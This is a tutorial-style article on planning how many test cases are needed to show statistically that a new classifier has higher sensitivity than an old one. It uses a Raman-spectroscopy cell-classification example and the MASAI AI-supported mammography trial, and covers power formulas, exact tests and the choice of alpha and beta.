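# How many test cases are needed to show that a new classifier has higher sensitivity than an old one

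## What has to be shown, and the two ways to be wrong

A classifier is a rule, now usually learned from examples, that assigns each item to one of several classes, such as a cell to a cell type or a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". Its sensitivity for a class, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of items in that class that it identifies correctly. Testers estimate sensitivity by running the classifier on a limited number of cases whose true class is known, and a different set of cases would give a somewhat different estimate. Anyone who wants to show that a new classifier has higher sensitivity than an old one therefore has to decide beforehand how many cases are needed to distinguish a real improvement from this variation.

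Researchers often skip that step. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a 2023 conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method beat its predecessors, but only 13% of those on classification backed the claim with a significance test. The median gain in accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) was 0.01, on a median test set of 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a gain that small needs a test set at least eight times as large.

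### Sensitivity from a table of counts

The example used throughout comes from work on finding tumour cells in blood. These cells are extremely rare in a patient's sample, which makes them hard to use for diagnosis. Neugebauer, Bocklitz and colleagues (2010), in *Towards detection and identification of circulating tumour cells using Raman spectroscopy*, held single cells in a laser beam and recorded their Raman spectra. A small part of the light a cell scatters changes wavelength, and the pattern of changes depends on the cell's chemistry. A classifier trained on the spectra of 1,210 cells distinguished tumour cells from healthy ones with a sensitivity above 99.7%. It identified the exact cell type correctly about 92% of the time.

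Several of the same researchers returned to the harder task in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013). They had about 2,550 spectra of five cell types: red blood cells, white blood cells, a leukaemia cell line and two breast cancer cell lines, MCF-7 and BT-20. Their deliberately restricted classifier had a sensitivity of 0.75 for BT-20. It misclassified the other BT-20 cells as MCF-7 or leukaemia cells in roughly equal numbers.

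Suppose a tester runs this classifier on 25 cells of each type. The paper's error rates would give the following counts, rounded to whole cells.

| True type | Assigned to BT-20 | Assigned to another type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT-20 | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Any of the other four | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The sensitivity for BT-20, calculated from the first row alone, is 19/25 = 0.76, as near to 0.75 as 25 cells allow. The second row gives the false positive rate, the share of cells of other types that the classifier assigns to BT-20, which is 3/100 = 0.03. The first column gives the precision, the share of cells labelled BT-20 that really are BT-20, which is 19/22 ≈ 0.86. Precision changes with how common BT-20 cells are in the sample.

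This laboratory has only 25 test cases for sensitivity to BT-20, because only 25 of its 125 cells are BT-20. A classifier that never answered "BT-20" would still be right on the other 100 when the question is "BT-20 or not", but its sensitivity would be zero. Adding a thousand red blood cells, which are easy to recognise, would reduce the false positive rate to almost nothing and leave the sensitivity at 19/25. Beleites and colleagues make the same point about their five-class problem, where pure guessing keeps the false positive rate between 0.15 and 0.23 but finds only about one BT-20 cell in five.

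Now suppose the group improves its instrument and expects the new classifier to reach a sensitivity of 0.90. This is plausible because a less restricted classifier of the same family, trained on 20,000 simulated spectra per class, reached 0.91. The group believes that the true sensitivity is p_old = 0.75 for the old classifier and p_new = 0.90 for the new one, and wants to show that p_new is higher than p_old.

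### How much 25 cases reveal

The standard model of such a test is a series of tosses of a biased coin. Each of n cases is a yes/no trial that the classifier gets right with the same probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome on one cell tells the tester nothing about the outcome on the next beyond what p already does. (Cells from the same culture batch may well break that assumption.) The number of correct cases, k, then follows the binomial distribution:

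P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The observed sensitivity is k/n. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), so the sum of n independent trials has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(k/n) = p(1 − p)/n

For p = 0.75 and n = 25, the variance of the observed sensitivity is 0.0075, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.087. An observed sensitivity nine points away from the truth is therefore common. Under the binomial formula, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.75 will get 22 or more of 25 cells right in about one test in ten, giving an observed sensitivity of 0.88 or higher. It will get 15 or fewer right in about one test in fourteen, giving 0.60 or lower. Because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many cases.

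In practice the tester knows k and wants to estimate p. A confidence interval is a range for p computed by a method that, over many repeated tests, would capture the true value in a stated share of them, usually 95%. The "exact" method, also called the Clopper-Pearson method, uses the binomial distribution directly. For 19 correct cases out of 25, the lower limit is the value of p at which 19 or more correct cases would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which 19 or fewer would. These limits are 0.55 and 0.91.

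So the old classifier's test result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 0.90, which is what the group hopes the new classifier will have.

The result is only just compatible with 0.90, though, and that depends on how the interval is calculated. As *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out, the word "exact" refers to the distribution. The coverage is at least 95% and often higher, so the interval tends to be wider than it needs to be. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found this excess in simulations built on real classification results. For accuracy, which is a proportion like sensitivity, the Wilson interval, an alternative based on a normal approximation, did best on very small test sets. For 19 out of 25, it runs from 0.57 to 0.89, just short of 0.90. Because the choice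 of interval changes whether the old classifier could be as good as the new one, 25 cases leave that question largely unsettled.

Adding cases narrows the interval around a measured sensitivity only slowly. For 90 correct out of 100, Beleites and colleagues give a Bayesian interval from 0.83 to 0.94. Their method treats every sensitivity as equally plausible before the test, then takes the shortest range that holds 95% of the probability afterwards; the exact method gives 0.82 to 0.95. For white blood cells, which are easy to recognise, they would call 0.83 quite bad and 0.94 quite good, so even 100 cases were too few for a practical judgement. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.10 takes 141 cases at an observed sensitivity of 0.90 and nearly 290 at 0.75, because p(1 − p) grows as p approaches one half. André and colleagues put the typical requirement for that width at about 250 cases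 across their classification tasks. Even a perfect score on a few cases leaves a wide interval, which for six correct out of six reaches down to 0.65 by the Bayesian method.

### The two errors

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the two classifiers have equal sensitivity (p_new = p_old). The alternative is that their sensitivities differ. To plan the test, the planner assumes a particular improvement, delta = p_new − p_old, which here is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. After the test, the tester calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two equally sensitive classifiers would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant.

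This procedure can go wrong in two ways. The first is a type I error, which means claiming an improvement that does not exist. Suppose both classifiers have a sensitivity of 0.75. By chance, the new one could still get 24 of 25 cases right and the old one 16, and the group would announce an improvement. When the sensitivities are equal, the probability of this error is alpha, which the tester controls through the threshold. With alpha = 0.05, about one in twenty comparisons between equal classifiers ends in a false claim.

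Suppose instead that the new classifier's true sensitivity is 0.90. The old one gets 19 of 25 cases right and the new one 23, about what one would expect. If both had a true sensitivity of 0.84, the average of the two results, they would differ by four or more cases in about 17% of such tests. That is well above 5%, so the group cannot claim a difference and misses a real improvement. This is a type II error, and its probability is beta. Power is 1 − beta, the probability of showing an improvement of the assumed size when it exists.

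| Outcome of the test | If p_new = p_old = 0.75 | If p_old = 0.75 and p_new = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| The tester declares a difference | Type I error, probability alpha | Correct, probability 1 − beta (power) |
| The tester declares no difference | Correct, probability 1 − alpha | Type II error, probability beta |

The tester sets alpha by choosing a threshold, whatever the size of the test set. Beta depends on that threshold, the number of cases and the size of the improvement. With 25 separate cases for each classifier and alpha = 0.05, the power to show an increase in sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.90 is only about 0.3. After growing, measuring and classifying all the cells, the group would fail to show the improvement in about seven attempts out of ten, even though the new classifier misses fewer than half as many BT-20 cells as the old one.

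A non-significant result does not show that the two classifiers perform equally well. There may be no difference worth having, or the test may have been too small to reveal one, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, stress that the p-value alone cannot distinguish these cases. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites a finding that around half of research papers make the mistake of reporting non-significant results as showing no effect. This mistake also rewards poor testing. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, discuss replication projects that counted a non-significant original and a non-significant repeat as agreement, and observe that small enough samples will produce such agreement nearly every time. Similarly, if a non-significant result counted as evidence that a new classifier is no worse than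 an old one, anyone could produce that evidence by testing both on ten cases.

Claiming that two classifiers are equally sensitive requires a separate test, called an equivalence test. The tester first chooses the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and may claim equivalence only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Suppose both classifiers had got 19 of 25 right. The observed difference would be zero, but by the usual normal approximation the 90% interval would still run from about −0.20 to +0.20. That interval includes the improvement of 0.15 that the group was looking for, as well as a loss of the same size.

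### Which comparison, and what a plan needs

The comparison here is between two finished classifiers. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes this from comparing two training methods. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one fixed classifier and wants to know how well it will do on future cells. A company whose e-mail program learns to filter each user's junk mail ships a learning algorithm, so it needs to know how good the resulting filters tend to be. In the second case, the choice of training examples and any randomness in training add variation that can't be measured by testing a single trained classifier, however many test cases are used. Showing that the new BT-20 classifier beats the old one would therefore not show that its training method generally produces better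 classifiers. The example simplifies a little, because Beleites and colleagues obtained their 0.75 by averaging over many models, each trained on four fifths of the data, and then treated it for planning as the sensitivity of one old model tested on 25 cases.

To turn the two risks into a number of cases, a planner has to supply five things:

- the sensitivity of the old classifier, p_old, here 0.75 and itself uncertain;
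- the assumed improvement, delta, here 0.15;
- alpha, the acceptable risk of claiming a difference between equal classifiers, commonly 0.05;
- beta, the acceptable risk of missing the assumed improvement, commonly 0.20, which means a power of 0.80;
- whether both classifiers can judge the same cases. A new way of analysing spectra can be run on the stored measurements, whereas a new instrument needs cells to measure, and for BT-20 that meant growing new cultures.

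## Calculating the number of cases for two separate test sets of equal size

Suppose the new instrument needs fresh cells, so that each classifier has its own test set of n BT-20 cells. After the test, the tester subtracts one observed sensitivity from the other:

D = k_new/n − k_old/n

If the group repeated the whole experiment many times with new cells, D would vary. The number of cases needed depends on how much D would vary if the two classifiers were equally sensitive, and how much it would vary if the new one were more sensitive.

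### Two bell curves

The two test sets share no cells, so the two results are independent and their variances add:

Var(D) = p_old(1 − p_old)/n + p_new(1 − p_new)/n

Unless n is small or a sensitivity is very close to 1, D approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The mean and standard deviation completely determine this distribution.

If the sensitivities are equal, the curve is centred on zero. The tester doesn't know the shared sensitivity and estimates it by pooling, which means dividing all the correct answers by all 2n cases. A planner has no results to pool yet. But if the improvement is real, the pooled estimate will fall near the mean of the two sensitivities, p̄ = (p_old + p_new)/2, so the planner uses that value:

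s₀ = √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n]

If the improvement is real, the curve is centred on delta, and its standard deviation comes straight from the variance above:

s₁ = √{[p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)]/n}

Let z(q) be the point on the standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) with a share q of the area to its left. In a two-sided test, we claim a difference when D is more than z(1 − alpha/2) · s₀ from zero. Each tail of the first curve then holds alpha/2 of the area, so the risk of a false claim is alpha.

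The power is the share of the second curve that lies beyond the upper threshold. For that share to equal 1 − beta, the threshold has to lie z(1 − beta) · s₁ below the centre of the second curve. The distance from zero to delta therefore consists of two stretches, one on each side of the threshold:

delta = z(1 − alpha/2) · s₀ + z(1 − beta) · s₁

(A sliver of the second curve also lies beyond the lower threshold, where the tester would declare the new classifier worse. At any sensible sample size it is negligible.)

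Both standard deviations contain 1/√n. Multiplying the equation by √n, dividing by delta and squaring gives the number of cases per classifier:

n = [z(1 − alpha/2) · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z(1 − beta) · √(p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new))]² / delta²

The *Statistical primer* on sample size and power calculations gives the same formula for comparing any two proportions. It also gives the usual values of z, which are z(0.975) = 1.960 for alpha = 0.05 and z(0.80) = 0.842 for a power of 0.80.

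### The BT-20 classifier

For p_old = 0.75 and p_new = 0.90, the mean is p̄ = 0.825 and delta is 0.15. The first term of the formula covers the risk of a false claim:

1.960 × √(2 × 0.825 × 0.175) = 1.960 × 0.5374 = 1.053

The second covers the risk of missing the improvement:

0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.842 × 0.5268 = 0.443

The two terms add up to 1.4965, and 1.4965²/0.15² = 99.5, so the group needs 100 BT-20 cells for each classifier, or 200 in all. Beleites and colleagues reach the same answer, but their laboratory has only 25 of these cells.

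With 100 cells in each test set, s₀ is 0.054 and the threshold is about 0.105, so the new classifier has to get 10 or 11 more cells right than the old one. The expected lead is 15 cells, and s₁ is 0.053, or about five cells. A lead four cells smaller than expected is still significant, so about four tests out of five will give a significant result.

With 25 cells each, both curves are twice as wide. The threshold rises to 0.21, which is more than the improvement the group expects to see. A test of that size succeeds only when chance flatters the new classifier or hurts the old one. Rearranging the formula gives its power, where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x:

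power = Φ{[delta · √n − z(1 − alpha/2) · √(2p̄(1 − p̄))] / √(p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new))}

For n = 25 the result is 0.28, the power of about 0.3 mentioned earlier.

Leaving out the second term makes n too small, because the expected difference would only just reach significance. For BT-20, n would be only 50 cells per classifier. The threshold would then sit at the centre of the second curve, and half of all tests would miss the improvement.

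The same formula applies to any proportion of correct answers. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) compares a radiologist who classifies 90% of X-ray images correctly with a program expected to reach 95%. For separate groups of patients and the same two error rates, it calculates that each group needs 435 patients, which matches the formula's result.

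### The continuity correction

The number of correct answers is always a whole number, but the bell curve is smooth, so some testers apply a continuity correction, which slightly reduces the observed difference before they compare it with the threshold. If the total number of correct answers is fixed, moving one from the old classifier to the new one changes D by 2/n. The correction subtracts half of that step, 1/n.

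A planner who replaces delta with delta − 1/n in the derivation, and solves for n again, gets a larger number:

n_corrected = (n/4) · [1 + √(1 + 4/(n · delta))]²

For BT-20, the correction raises n from 99.5 to 112.5, so the group would need 113 cells per classifier. Whatever the sensitivities are, the correction adds roughly 2/delta cases to each test set, or 13 here.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether the extra cases are necessary. Gordon and Watson (1996), in *The myth of continuity-corrected sample size formulae*, accept the corrected formula as one of the best-regarded approximations for Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the bell curve. But they dispute that the formula follows from a consistent use of the continuity correction.

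One might object that the corrected formula applies the half-step correction to the test but not to the power calculation. The corrected test rejects when D − 1/n exceeds the threshold. Power is the probability of this happening if the improvement is real, and calculating it also means approximating whole-number counts by a smooth curve. Applying the same correction there adds 1/n back, so the two corrections cancel, apart from rounding, and leave the uncorrected formula.

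The manual for Hmisc, a package for the statistics language R, cites Gordon and Watson's paper and omits the correction for practical reasons. According to Hmisc's *Power and Sample Size for Two-Sample Binomial Test*, simulations show that the uncorrected formulas are quite accurate and that the corrected test has much lower power. Keaven Anderson's manual page *Testing, Confidence Intervals, Sample Size and Power for Comparing Two Binomial Rates* adds that the corrected test makes fewer false claims than its stated alpha allows. As a result, the corrected test misses more real improvements.

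### Exact tests

Fisher's exact test is usually recommended for small samples. It holds the total number of correct answers fixed and calculates how often a random division of them between two equally sensitive classifiers would be at least as lopsided as the observed one. It does this by counting the possible divisions, so its false positive rate never exceeds the stated alpha and is often well below it.

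Suppose the old classifier misses 26 of its 100 cells and the new one misses 14 of its 100. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.051, just too high to claim an improvement. With the same total of 40 misses, the next more lopsided result is 27 against 13, which gives 0.021. No result is possible between these two, so with 40 misses in total the test's risk of a false claim is 2.1%, even though the tester was willing to accept 5%. For 26 against 14, the bell-curve test gives 0.034 without the correction and 0.052 with it. The corrected test thus gives results close to those of Fisher's test and is similarly conservative.

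The larger number is the right one for a tester who intends to use Fisher's test, which does need more than 100 cells, however one derives the formula. Casagrande, Pike and Smith (1978) published exact sample sizes in *The Power Function of the “Exact” Test for Comparing Two Binomial Distributions* because an approximation then in use gave numbers that were too low. They proposed the corrected formula as a shortcut that same year. The software company StatsDirect offers the corrected number specifically for people who will use Fisher's test or the corrected test.

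The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator* gives the corrected formula's error as 1% or less over fairly wide ranges. The error can be larger when sensitivity is close to 1. For example, to show a rise from 0.80 to 0.97 with a power of 0.80, Fisher's test needs 60 cases per classifier, but the corrected formula gives 66.

An unconditional exact test can need fewer cases than Fisher's because it doesn't treat the total number of correct answers as fixed. It considers every pair of results the two classifiers could have produced and finds the largest probability of a false claim across all sensitivities they could share. Many more distinct results are then possible, so this probability can come closer to the chosen alpha. In the example with sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.97, such a test needs 52 cases per classifier, eight fewer than Fisher's.

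The advantage is fairly general. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) compares the power of Fisher's test with that of two unconditional tests over a grid of 99 by 99 pairs of true proportions, and the unconditional tests do better. Unconditional tests used to be rare because they take far more computation, but that is no longer much of an obstacle. A laboratory that has to grow every test cell can use them to reduce the number of cases it needs.

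### Checking the power by simulation

A planner can check any of these numbers without trusting a formula, by running the experiment many times on a computer:

1. Draw k_old at random from the binomial distribution with n = 100 and p = 0.75, and k_new from the one with n = 100 and p = 0.90.
2. Run the planned test on the two counts and record whether it declares a difference.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
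4. Divide the number of declared differences by 10,000. The result is the estimated power.
5. Repeat everything with both sensitivities set to 0.75. The share of declared differences now estimates the actual risk of a false claim.

The estimate has sampling error, but with 10,000 repetitions and a power near 0.80, it will usually lie within 0.008 of the true value, which is close enough for planning.

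Step 2 has to use the same statistical test that the tester will use on the real results, including any correction, because otherwise the simulation checks a different plan.

For test sets this small, a computer can calculate the exact power without random draws. With 100 cells per classifier, there are only 101 × 101 possible pairs of counts, and the power is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that lead to a claim. For alpha = 0.05, this gives the following results.

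| Test | Power if sensitivities are 0.75 and 0.90 | False claims if both are 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve test, uncorrected | 0.82 | 4.9% |
| Bell-curve test, corrected | 0.75 | 3.4% |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.76 | 3.4% |

For the uncorrected test, 100 cells in each test set are slightly more than enough. With the same number of cells, Fisher's test would miss the improvement nearly one time in four. Increasing each test set to 113 cells raises the power of Fisher's test to 0.82, so the corrected formula gives slightly more cells than needed here.

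Beleites and colleagues warn that the formula behind their 100 cases overestimates power in small samples. In this example, it does so only if the tester uses Fisher's test, not the uncorrected one. They think the error matters little, because nobody knows the new classifier's sensitivity exactly and the result is a rough estimate. That seems right for the difference between 100 and 113. The choice of test still belongs in the plan, since a tester who sees the results first could pick whichever test gives a p-value below 0.05, as with the 26 and 14 misses above.

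The uncorrected test's risk of a false claim depends on the sensitivity the two classifiers share, and at some values it rises slightly above 5%, which the table doesn't show. A tester who must guarantee that the risk stays within 5%, perhaps for a regulator, should use an exact test and calculate the number of cases for that test. Otherwise the uncorrected test is a reasonable choice at this size.

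Simulation is also useful when no formula fits the plan. For example, the planner can draw the old classifier's sensitivity from a range in step 1 instead of fixing it at 0.75, or make the results for cells from the same culture batch correlated.

### Software for the calculation

In Hmisc, bsamsize(0.75, 0.90) returns 99.54 cases for each classifier, using the default alpha of 0.05 and power of 0.80. The package's bpower function calculates the power for given numbers of cases, and bpower.sim estimates it by simulation, with 10,000 repetitions by default.

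In bpower, n is the total number of cells in both groups. A planner who enters n = 100, meaning 100 cells per classifier, gets the power for 50 per classifier, which is 0.51. Entering the group sizes separately as n1 and n2 avoids this mistake.

Anderson's manual page describes an alternative, nBinomial, that is consistent with bsamsize but defaults to a one-sided test with alpha = 0.025 and a power of 0.90. It returns the total for both groups. A one-sided alpha of 0.025 has practically the same effect as a two-sided alpha of 0.05, but the higher power increases the number of cases required.

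Fay's R package exact2x2, presented in *Exact Tests and Confidence Intervals for 2x2 Tables* (2024), calculates power and sample size for both Fisher's exact test and unconditional exact tests. The free program G*Power offers both kinds of exact test as well as the bell-curve test, as *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* explains. The commercial package SAS uses an approximation for Fisher's test, so its answer may differ by a few cases from an exact one. If two programs give different answers for the same plan, the first thing to check is which test each one uses.

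### A real comparison with separate groups

The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In one arm, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is the standard method. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read them and marked suspicious areas. The new classifier is therefore the combination of radiologists and AI system. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one arm, so the two arms are separate test sets.

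Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with a p-value of 0.031. The trial included about 106,000 women, but only the few with cancer count towards sensitivity.

We can calculate the number of cancers in each arm from the published rates. A cancer counted as missed, or an "interval cancer", if it was found after the screening, either before the next one or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women in the AI arm and 1.76 per thousand in the other. Multiplying these rates by the arm sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 82 and 93 missed cancers. Missed cancers were 19.5% of all cancers in the AI arm and 26.2% in the other, so the totals were about 82/0.195 = 420 and 93/0.262 = 355.

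| Arm | Women | Cancers | Found at screening | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 53,043 | 420 | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |
| Without AI | 52,872 | 355 | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |

Now suppose another country wants to repeat the comparison and assumes that these two sensitivities are the true ones. With p̄ = 0.7715 and delta = 0.067, the formula gives

n = (1.164 + 0.498)²/0.067² ≈ 615

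cancers per arm at a power of 0.80. The Swedish trial had a little over 60% of that number. A repeat of the same size would have a power of only about 0.6.

The number of women needed is the number of cancers needed divided by the share of women who have cancer. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* includes this division in its version of the formula. In MASAI, 775 of 105,915 women had cancer, or 7.3 per thousand, so the repeat would need about 84,000 women per arm and 168,000 in all.

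The Swedish researchers found a significant difference with fewer cancers than the formula requires. This is consistent with the formula, because at a power of 0.6, six in ten such trials find a significant difference. With these numbers of cancers, an observed gap of about 5.9 percentage points is enough for significance, and theirs was 6.7. The trial was designed mainly to show that AI-supported reading did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers, and sensitivity was a secondary outcome.

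The 0.6 is calculated from the same observed gap as the p-value, so it adds no evidence about whether the Swedish result is right. It is useful for planning the next trial, but may be optimistic. By the usual normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 12.6 percentage points. If the true difference is near the lower end, even 168,000 women would be far too few.

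The choice of test matters less here than it did with 100 cells. For the counts in the table, the p-value is 0.027 with the uncorrected test and 0.033 with the corrected one. The published p-value is 0.031.

A harder problem is deciding which tumours to count as cancers. The two arms were almost the same size, yet doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI arm: screening detected 76 more, and 11 fewer came to light later, a drop that chance could easily explain (p = 0.41). Some of the 65 extra cancers may also be due to chance, but some may be slow-growing tumours that nobody would have noticed within two years without AI. Such a tumour is counted only if screening finds it, so it can only raise the measured sensitivity.

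Adding 65 cancers, all found at screening, to the arm without AI would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%, even though the number of missed cancers would stay the same. The formula assumes that both classifiers are tested on cases from the same population and that these cases are identified independently of the classifiers' outputs. The BT-20 test meets the second condition because the laboratory knows which culture each cell came from before either classifier processes it.

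## Choosing alpha and beta

The figure of 100 BT-20 cells per classifier assumes alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.20. The laboratory chooses both values according to the risk of error it will accept, and accepting less risk requires more cells.

### The trade-off when the number of cases is fixed

Suppose the laboratory has 100 cells for each classifier and can't grow any more. All that remains to choose is how large a lead the new classifier needs before the tester declares a difference. A stricter alpha demands a larger lead, so chance produces fewer false claims. But the expected lead is still 15 cells, and the closer the threshold comes to 15, the more often a real improvement falls short of it. The power formula for equal test sets gives these values:

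| Alpha (two-sided) | Lead needed with 100 cells each | Beta with 100 cells each | Beta with 25 cells each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 7 cells | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | about 9 cells | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 10 or 11 cells | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | about 14 cells | 0.41 | 0.89 |

As alpha gets stricter, preventing each further false claim adds more misses. With 100 cells each, lowering alpha from 0.10 to 0.05 prevents five false claims in every 100 comparisons of equal classifiers and adds about eight misses in every 100 comparisons where the improvement is real. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 prevents four more false claims and adds 21 more misses.

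With 25 cells each, no choice of alpha gives an acceptable test. To lower beta to 0.20, the tester would have to raise alpha to about 0.57, and the test would then find a difference between equal classifiers more than half the time.

### Reducing both risks with more cases

More cases make both bell curves narrower, so both risks can fall together. For an increase in sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.90, the formula gives the following numbers of cases per classifier, rounded up:

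| Alpha (two-sided) | Beta = 0.20 | Beta = 0.10 | Beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79 | 109 | 137 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 133 | 164 |
| 0.01 | 149 | 189 | 226 |

(The entry for 0.10 and 0.10 is 108.02 before rounding, so 108 cases would do just as well in practice.)

A simpler expression explains the pattern. The two square roots in the formula are nearly the same here, 0.537 and 0.527. Treating them as equal makes the number of cases roughly proportional to

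[z(1 − alpha/2) + z(1 − beta)]²

For alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.20 this is (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85. Reducing beta to 0.10 makes it (1.960 + 1.282)² = 10.51, or 34% more. The increase in the table is nearly the same, from 100 to 133. The sensitivities don't appear in this expression, so for other classifiers and other assumed improvements too, raising the power from 0.80 to 0.90 requires about a third more cases, and lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 requires about 50% more.

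The number of cells needed grows slowly as alpha gets stricter, because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly. Cutting alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 raises z only from 1.96 to 2.81, and the number of cells rises from 100 to 170.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test can find the new classifier better or worse than the old one. If the two are equally sensitive, about half of any false findings will be in each direction, so with alpha = 0.05 the risk of wrongly declaring the new classifier better is only about 0.025. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a two-sided test at 0.05 in a drug trial likewise generally limits the chance of falsely finding a benefit to about 0.025.

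A one-sided test can detect only an improvement, and it puts all of alpha in the upper tail. At an alpha of 0.025, it needs 100 cells per classifier, the same number as a two-sided test at 0.05. At an alpha of 0.05, it needs 79, the same number as a two-sided test at 0.10.

Beleites and colleagues define their alpha of 0.05 as the probability of wrongly concluding that the new classifier is better, which is a one-sided risk. But they calculated that they needed 100 cases using Hmisc, whose functions assume a two-sided test, so their plan limits this risk to 0.025. A one-sided test at 0.05, which matches their definition, would need 79.

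A laboratory can reasonably test in one direction only, because it will keep its old classifier whether the new one is worse or equally good and so doesn't need to distinguish these cases. But a one-sided test at 0.05 has twice the risk of wrongly declaring the new classifier better as the two-sided test most readers assume when they see "p < 0.05". A tester can also switch to a one-sided test after seeing which classifier is ahead. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2006), the European drug regulator's guidance, acknowledges that statisticians disagree about one-sided tests and says it is preferable to set their alpha at half the two-sided value. This rule is sensible for classifiers too, and it means that a one-sided test needs no fewer cases than a two-sided one.

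### The case for 0.05 and 0.20

With the usual values, researchers don't have to estimate how serious an error would be, and readers can judge many comparisons by the same standard. Using these values also prevents a developer from picking a lenient alpha for its own product.

EMEA gives the conventional type I error as 5% or less and the conventional type II error as 10% to 20%, but accepts that other values may sometimes be preferable. It suggests considering how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and keeping beta especially low when a trial would be hard to repeat. A laboratory that must grow new cell cultures for every test therefore has some reason to keep beta low and plan for 133 cells.

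The usual alpha and beta also reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) traces this judgement to a 1988 recommendation by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which amounts to treating a false claim as four times as serious as a missed effect. Beta is therefore four times alpha. When alpha is fixed and the test set is small, however, the ratio can be much higher. With 25 cells for each classifier, beta is 0.72, more than 14 times alpha. The group is unlikely to have chosen that ratio deliberately.

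This is the main complaint of Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*. They argue that a tester who always uses 0.05 lets the number of cases determine the risk of a miss. In their example, a company that has to check whether it is damaging the environment will probably find nothing if it runs a small study with alpha = 0.05, and the public will suffer from any damage the study missed. Jerzy Neyman, who helped develop the theory of the two error rates, also opposed a universal alpha. He wrote in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019).

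### Setting the error rates from their costs

The alternative is to estimate the cost of each error and choose the error rates that make the expected cost as small as possible. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, gives the standard formula. Let P be the probability, before the test, that the improvement is real, let C₀ be the cost of a false claim and let C₁ be the cost of a miss. Then

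expected cost = (1 − P) · C₀ · alpha + P · C₁ · beta

For the BT-20 classifier, a false claim leads to a needless replacement only if it favours the new classifier, so with a two-sided test the relevant error probability is alpha/2 rather than alpha.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that a needless replacement would cost the laboratory €400,000 in equipment and retraining, and a missed improvement would cost €100,000. The group thinks the new classifier's sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.90 or still 0.75, so P = 0.5. With 100 cells each and alpha = 0.05, the expected cost of a needless replacement is 0.5 × 400,000 × 0.025 = €5,000. The expected cost of a missed improvement is 0.5 × 100,000 × 0.198 = €9,900, for a total of €14,900.

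The table shows the same calculation for other values of alpha, for a more pessimistic group, and for a laboratory where the two costs are swapped. Expected costs are in thousands of euros.

| Alpha | Beta | Replacement 400, miss 100, P = 0.5 | Replacement 400, miss 100, P = 0.2 | Replacement 100, miss 400, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 22 | 10 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 15 | 12 | 41 |
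| 0.10 | 0.12 | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 23 | 33 | 17 |

If needless replacement is the worse error and the new classifier has an even chance of being better, the alpha that minimizes expected loss is about 0.06, close to the conventional value. If only one new classifier in five is better, the best alpha falls to about 0.02, because there are more opportunities for false claims and fewer improvements to miss. If missing a better classifier is four times as bad as a needless replacement, the best alpha is about 0.36. This could apply if the classifier screens patients and each missed tumour cell may delay treatment.

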